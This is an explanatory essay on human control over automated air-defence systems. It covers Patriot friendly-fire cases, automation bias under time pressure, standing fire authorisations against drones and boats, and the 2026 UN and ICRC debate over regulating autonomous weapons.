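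The main example is the Patriot, which fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, including two against allied aircraft. The US Army had trusted the automatic mode so much that it cut its crews' training. A 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training decided to fire on one of the allied aircraft, a British Tornado. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute, three times the 20 seconds assumed in the table, so more time alone would probably not have saved the aircraft.

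Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system fires, but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, says that in practice the requirement can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

In an experiment by Hermanns and Teubner, cited by Borghoff and colleagues, time pressure pushed people towards rules of thumb and made them worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially in complex tasks. In another experiment, AI helped military intelligence analysts make better assessments under time pressure, but it helped little when the information was ambiguous or contradictory. If this also holds for air defence, the software's advice will be least useful on doubtful tracks, which are the ones exception-only approval leaves to a person.

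Bode and Watts relied on public sources and closely examined only crews that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Their study is strong evidence that human approval can be an empty formality, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Control before the raid

One reply to this criticism is that the person who fires has never been in sole control. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who interviewed military personnel about targeting, argues this in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that gives her own view. She describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night, who never sees the target and makes no legal assessment. He flies to the right area and presses a switch when the computer suggests it. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have examined the target beforehand, so Ekelhof concludes that control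 is spread over many people. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* adds the weapon's designers and the planners who decide where to use it.

The comparison with air defence is only partly right. Planners can examine a fixed compound in advance, but not a drone that hasn't taken off yet. But they can control the airspace it will fly through. If they keep helicopters out of the sector for an hour, the officer who approves a group of eight targets can't mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone. Closing the airspace to airliners protects civilians in the same way, though a country at war is more willing to do this than its neighbours are.

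Bode and Watts don't think such limits are enough, because air defences already operate under them and still shoot down the wrong aircraft. Their Patriot example supports both sides. The system's developers based its criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles on the many types in use worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria set before the war might have saved the Tornado, but so might a crew who knew enough to distrust the computer.

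### When there is nobody on board

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons rests on the idea that a machine should not decide to kill a person. A Shahed drone has no crew, and letting it through may kill people on the ground. This is a good reason to accept looser human control over weapons that target drones than over those that target soldiers or vehicles.

The argument for looser human control over fire at drones no longer applies when the track turns out to be a crewed aircraft. A system meant to fire only at drones may still hit an airliner, so the rules should depend on how likely that mistake is in a particular place. They can be much looser over a closed sector at night than beside a working airport.

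A drone that a defender shoots down also has to land somewhere, sometimes with its warhead intact. Ignoring air resistance, wreckage that falls from height h while moving forward at speed v travels a further

v × √(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). A piston-engined Shahed hit at 1,000 metres comes down up to 700 metres further on, and a jet hit at 5,000 metres up to 5 km further on. Air resistance shortens both distances. A standing authorisation can take this into account by allowing fire only where the wreckage would fall on fields or water. Over a city there may be no such place, and a person has to weigh the harm from the wreckage against the harm if the drone reaches its target.

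Boats are the hardest case. Defense One notes that a ship firing at a boat racing towards it in open water is unlikely to cause a disaster for bystanders. But in the crowded Strait of Hormuz, a standing authorisation to sink every fast small boat could kill fishing crews whom an officer with a camera would have recognised.

### What the Red Cross and governments accept

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and that restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It would limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature. A permitted automatic defence could therefore fire at a Shahed drone but not at a fishing dhow, even one being used to lay mines.

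Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar distinction in a 2019 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They think one strict rule for every weapon would be too restrictive, because looser human control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles. But they call it deeply problematic to let a weapon act without human restraint after launch when civilians are in the area.

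The United States explicitly accepts supervised automatic fire in its exemption for local defence against saturation attacks. Türkiye's position leaves room for it. According to a UN transcript, its delegation said that the references to control and judgement in the UN expert group's final report don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. That part of the statement doesn't mention air defence.

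The expert group adopted that report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory meeting. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had welcomed the draft and urged governments to start negotiating a binding treaty based on it. At their November conference in Geneva, governments instead gave the group two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity.

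The group discussed whether people can exercise control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. If the final instrument accepts that they can, it could permit standing authorisations with tight limits. If it does not, a defence would need a person who can still judge each target or group during the raid, and every automatic gun on a ship or airbase would need an exception.
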